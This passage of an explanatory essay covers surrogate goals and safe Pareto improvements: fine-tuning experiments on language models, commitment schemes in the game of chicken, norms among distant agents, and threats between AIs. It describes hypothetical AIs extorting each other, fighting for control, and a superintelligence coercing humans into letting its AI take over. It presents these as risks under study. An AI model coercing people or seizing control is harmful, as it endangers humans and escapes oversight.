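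The surrogate goal protects Alice only if Bob believes that her agent cares about it as much as about her. He must also be willing to threaten the surrogate goal instead of Alice, and he would not be if he wanted to hurt her. If the agent became bolder because it knew she was safe, Bob would have a reason to threaten her directly again. The agent also should not pursue the surrogate goal when no one is threatening it, for example by spending Alice's money to stop strangers from burning theirs.

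Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each included an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one. Instructing the model worked much less well than fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). A three-step method was about as good as fine-tuning at making the model respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, and it had the fewest side effects. The model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. The researchers separated the steps partly because a model that knew no real harm would follow might be less willing to give in. They did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, an old model, and did not test whether a threatener would trust the result.

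A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the players' interaction that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the idea in 2022. The players don't need to agree on who would have won. Disagreement about this can block other deals. In chicken, two drivers who each expect to get 5 would both turn down an agreement to toss a coin, which is worth only 3 to each.

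Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how the drivers could still reach an agreement if the second driver had another option, to concede, which would give her 0 and the first driver 8. She would never normally choose this, because swerving is always better for her. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and bind themselves to act on the result as follows:

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
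|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9 each | −2 each |
| Only one writes "dare" | 5 for that driver, 1 for the other | 5 for that driver, 3 for the other |
| Both write "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each |

If only the first driver writes "dare", for example, the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8 units. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5 in 12 and otherwise both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same incentives to dare as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers will therefore play the same way, in which case neither can be worse off.

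If the drivers cannot concede, they could involve an outsider. They agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead of crashing and then pay the outsider 24 units between them, so each still ends up with −9. They sell this promise to the outsider in advance and split the price, which is a net gain for them. If each writes "dare" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where they choose at random, the promise is worth two-thirds of a unit.

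These agreements depend on commitments that the other side can trust. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check only afterwards, and find that even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard. There may also be several improvements that favour different players. In the paper's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. The players therefore face the selection problem again, although they can still fall back on the original game.

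DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), propose programs that renegotiate. Each program keeps its original demands, but if these lead to conflict, it proposes a less destructive outcome, which it accepts if the other program proposes the same one. Two AIs might still fight for control, for example, but agree not to use a doomsday device. The other side will want to know that the demands are no higher than they would have been without renegotiation.

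People could accidentally prevent an AI from using such methods. For example, if its developers forbade it to change its values without human approval, and a war killed everyone who could approve the change, it could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a February 2026 workshop on how AI companies might make these improvements more likely. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni 2026) describes planned tests to identify current models that unwisely rule them out. Some readers doubt that this work is needed, since an AI powerful enough to be dangerous could presumably discover the methods itself. Researchers at the center think it probably would, but it might not do so before making commitments that ruled them out.

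### Norms among distant agents

Critch expects something more like a society than a series of private bargains. Agents that cannot communicate could still reason about which rules many different agents would accept, which he compares to moral philosophy. He thinks likely rules include respecting boundaries and asking for consent, for example by not interfering with another civilisation without its permission. A rule against coercion would fit well with these.

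It is less clear whether such norms would protect weaker minds. Critch says the norms are not laws of physics, humans often break their own, and AIs would probably not discover and obey them automatically. One commenter thinks more powerful agents have less to gain from cooperating, although an agent may not know how powerful it is compared with agents it has never met. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not.

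Kokotajlo is fairly hopeful, because people manage to cooperate although they are often bad at handling threats. Many families would pay a ransom, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai replies that human exploiters need their victims alive to work, and that victims will rebel if they are made too unhappy. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI with its goals and let that AI take over, so it would not need them afterwards.

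Shared norms could also harm humans if the AIs that gained from faster AI development agreed to punish anyone who delayed it. But a rule about consent could protect agents with many different goals, including those that would have gained from a delay. This makes a norm of punishment less likely, though it does not show that any norm will prevail.

### Threats between AIs

Several writers who don't think a future AI can extort people living today still worry about AIs extorting one another. Two AIs might be able to read each other's code and could commit themselves more firmly than people can. Each could then have good reason to believe the other's threats and to carry out its own.

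Greater intelligence may not prevent this. Dai points out that people give in to threats of hell and that governments negotiate with terrorists, so an AI that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better at handling threats. An early AI could also make a bad commitment that later, wiser AIs could not undo. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

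These threats could harm people they were not meant to coerce. Someone who wanted to coerce an AI that cared about humans could threaten to harm humans, including those who had never heard of the threat. An AI that cared only about paperclips would give its enemies no such reason to harm humans. Kokotajlo suggests that if an AI with good values kept getting into fights, we might wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.
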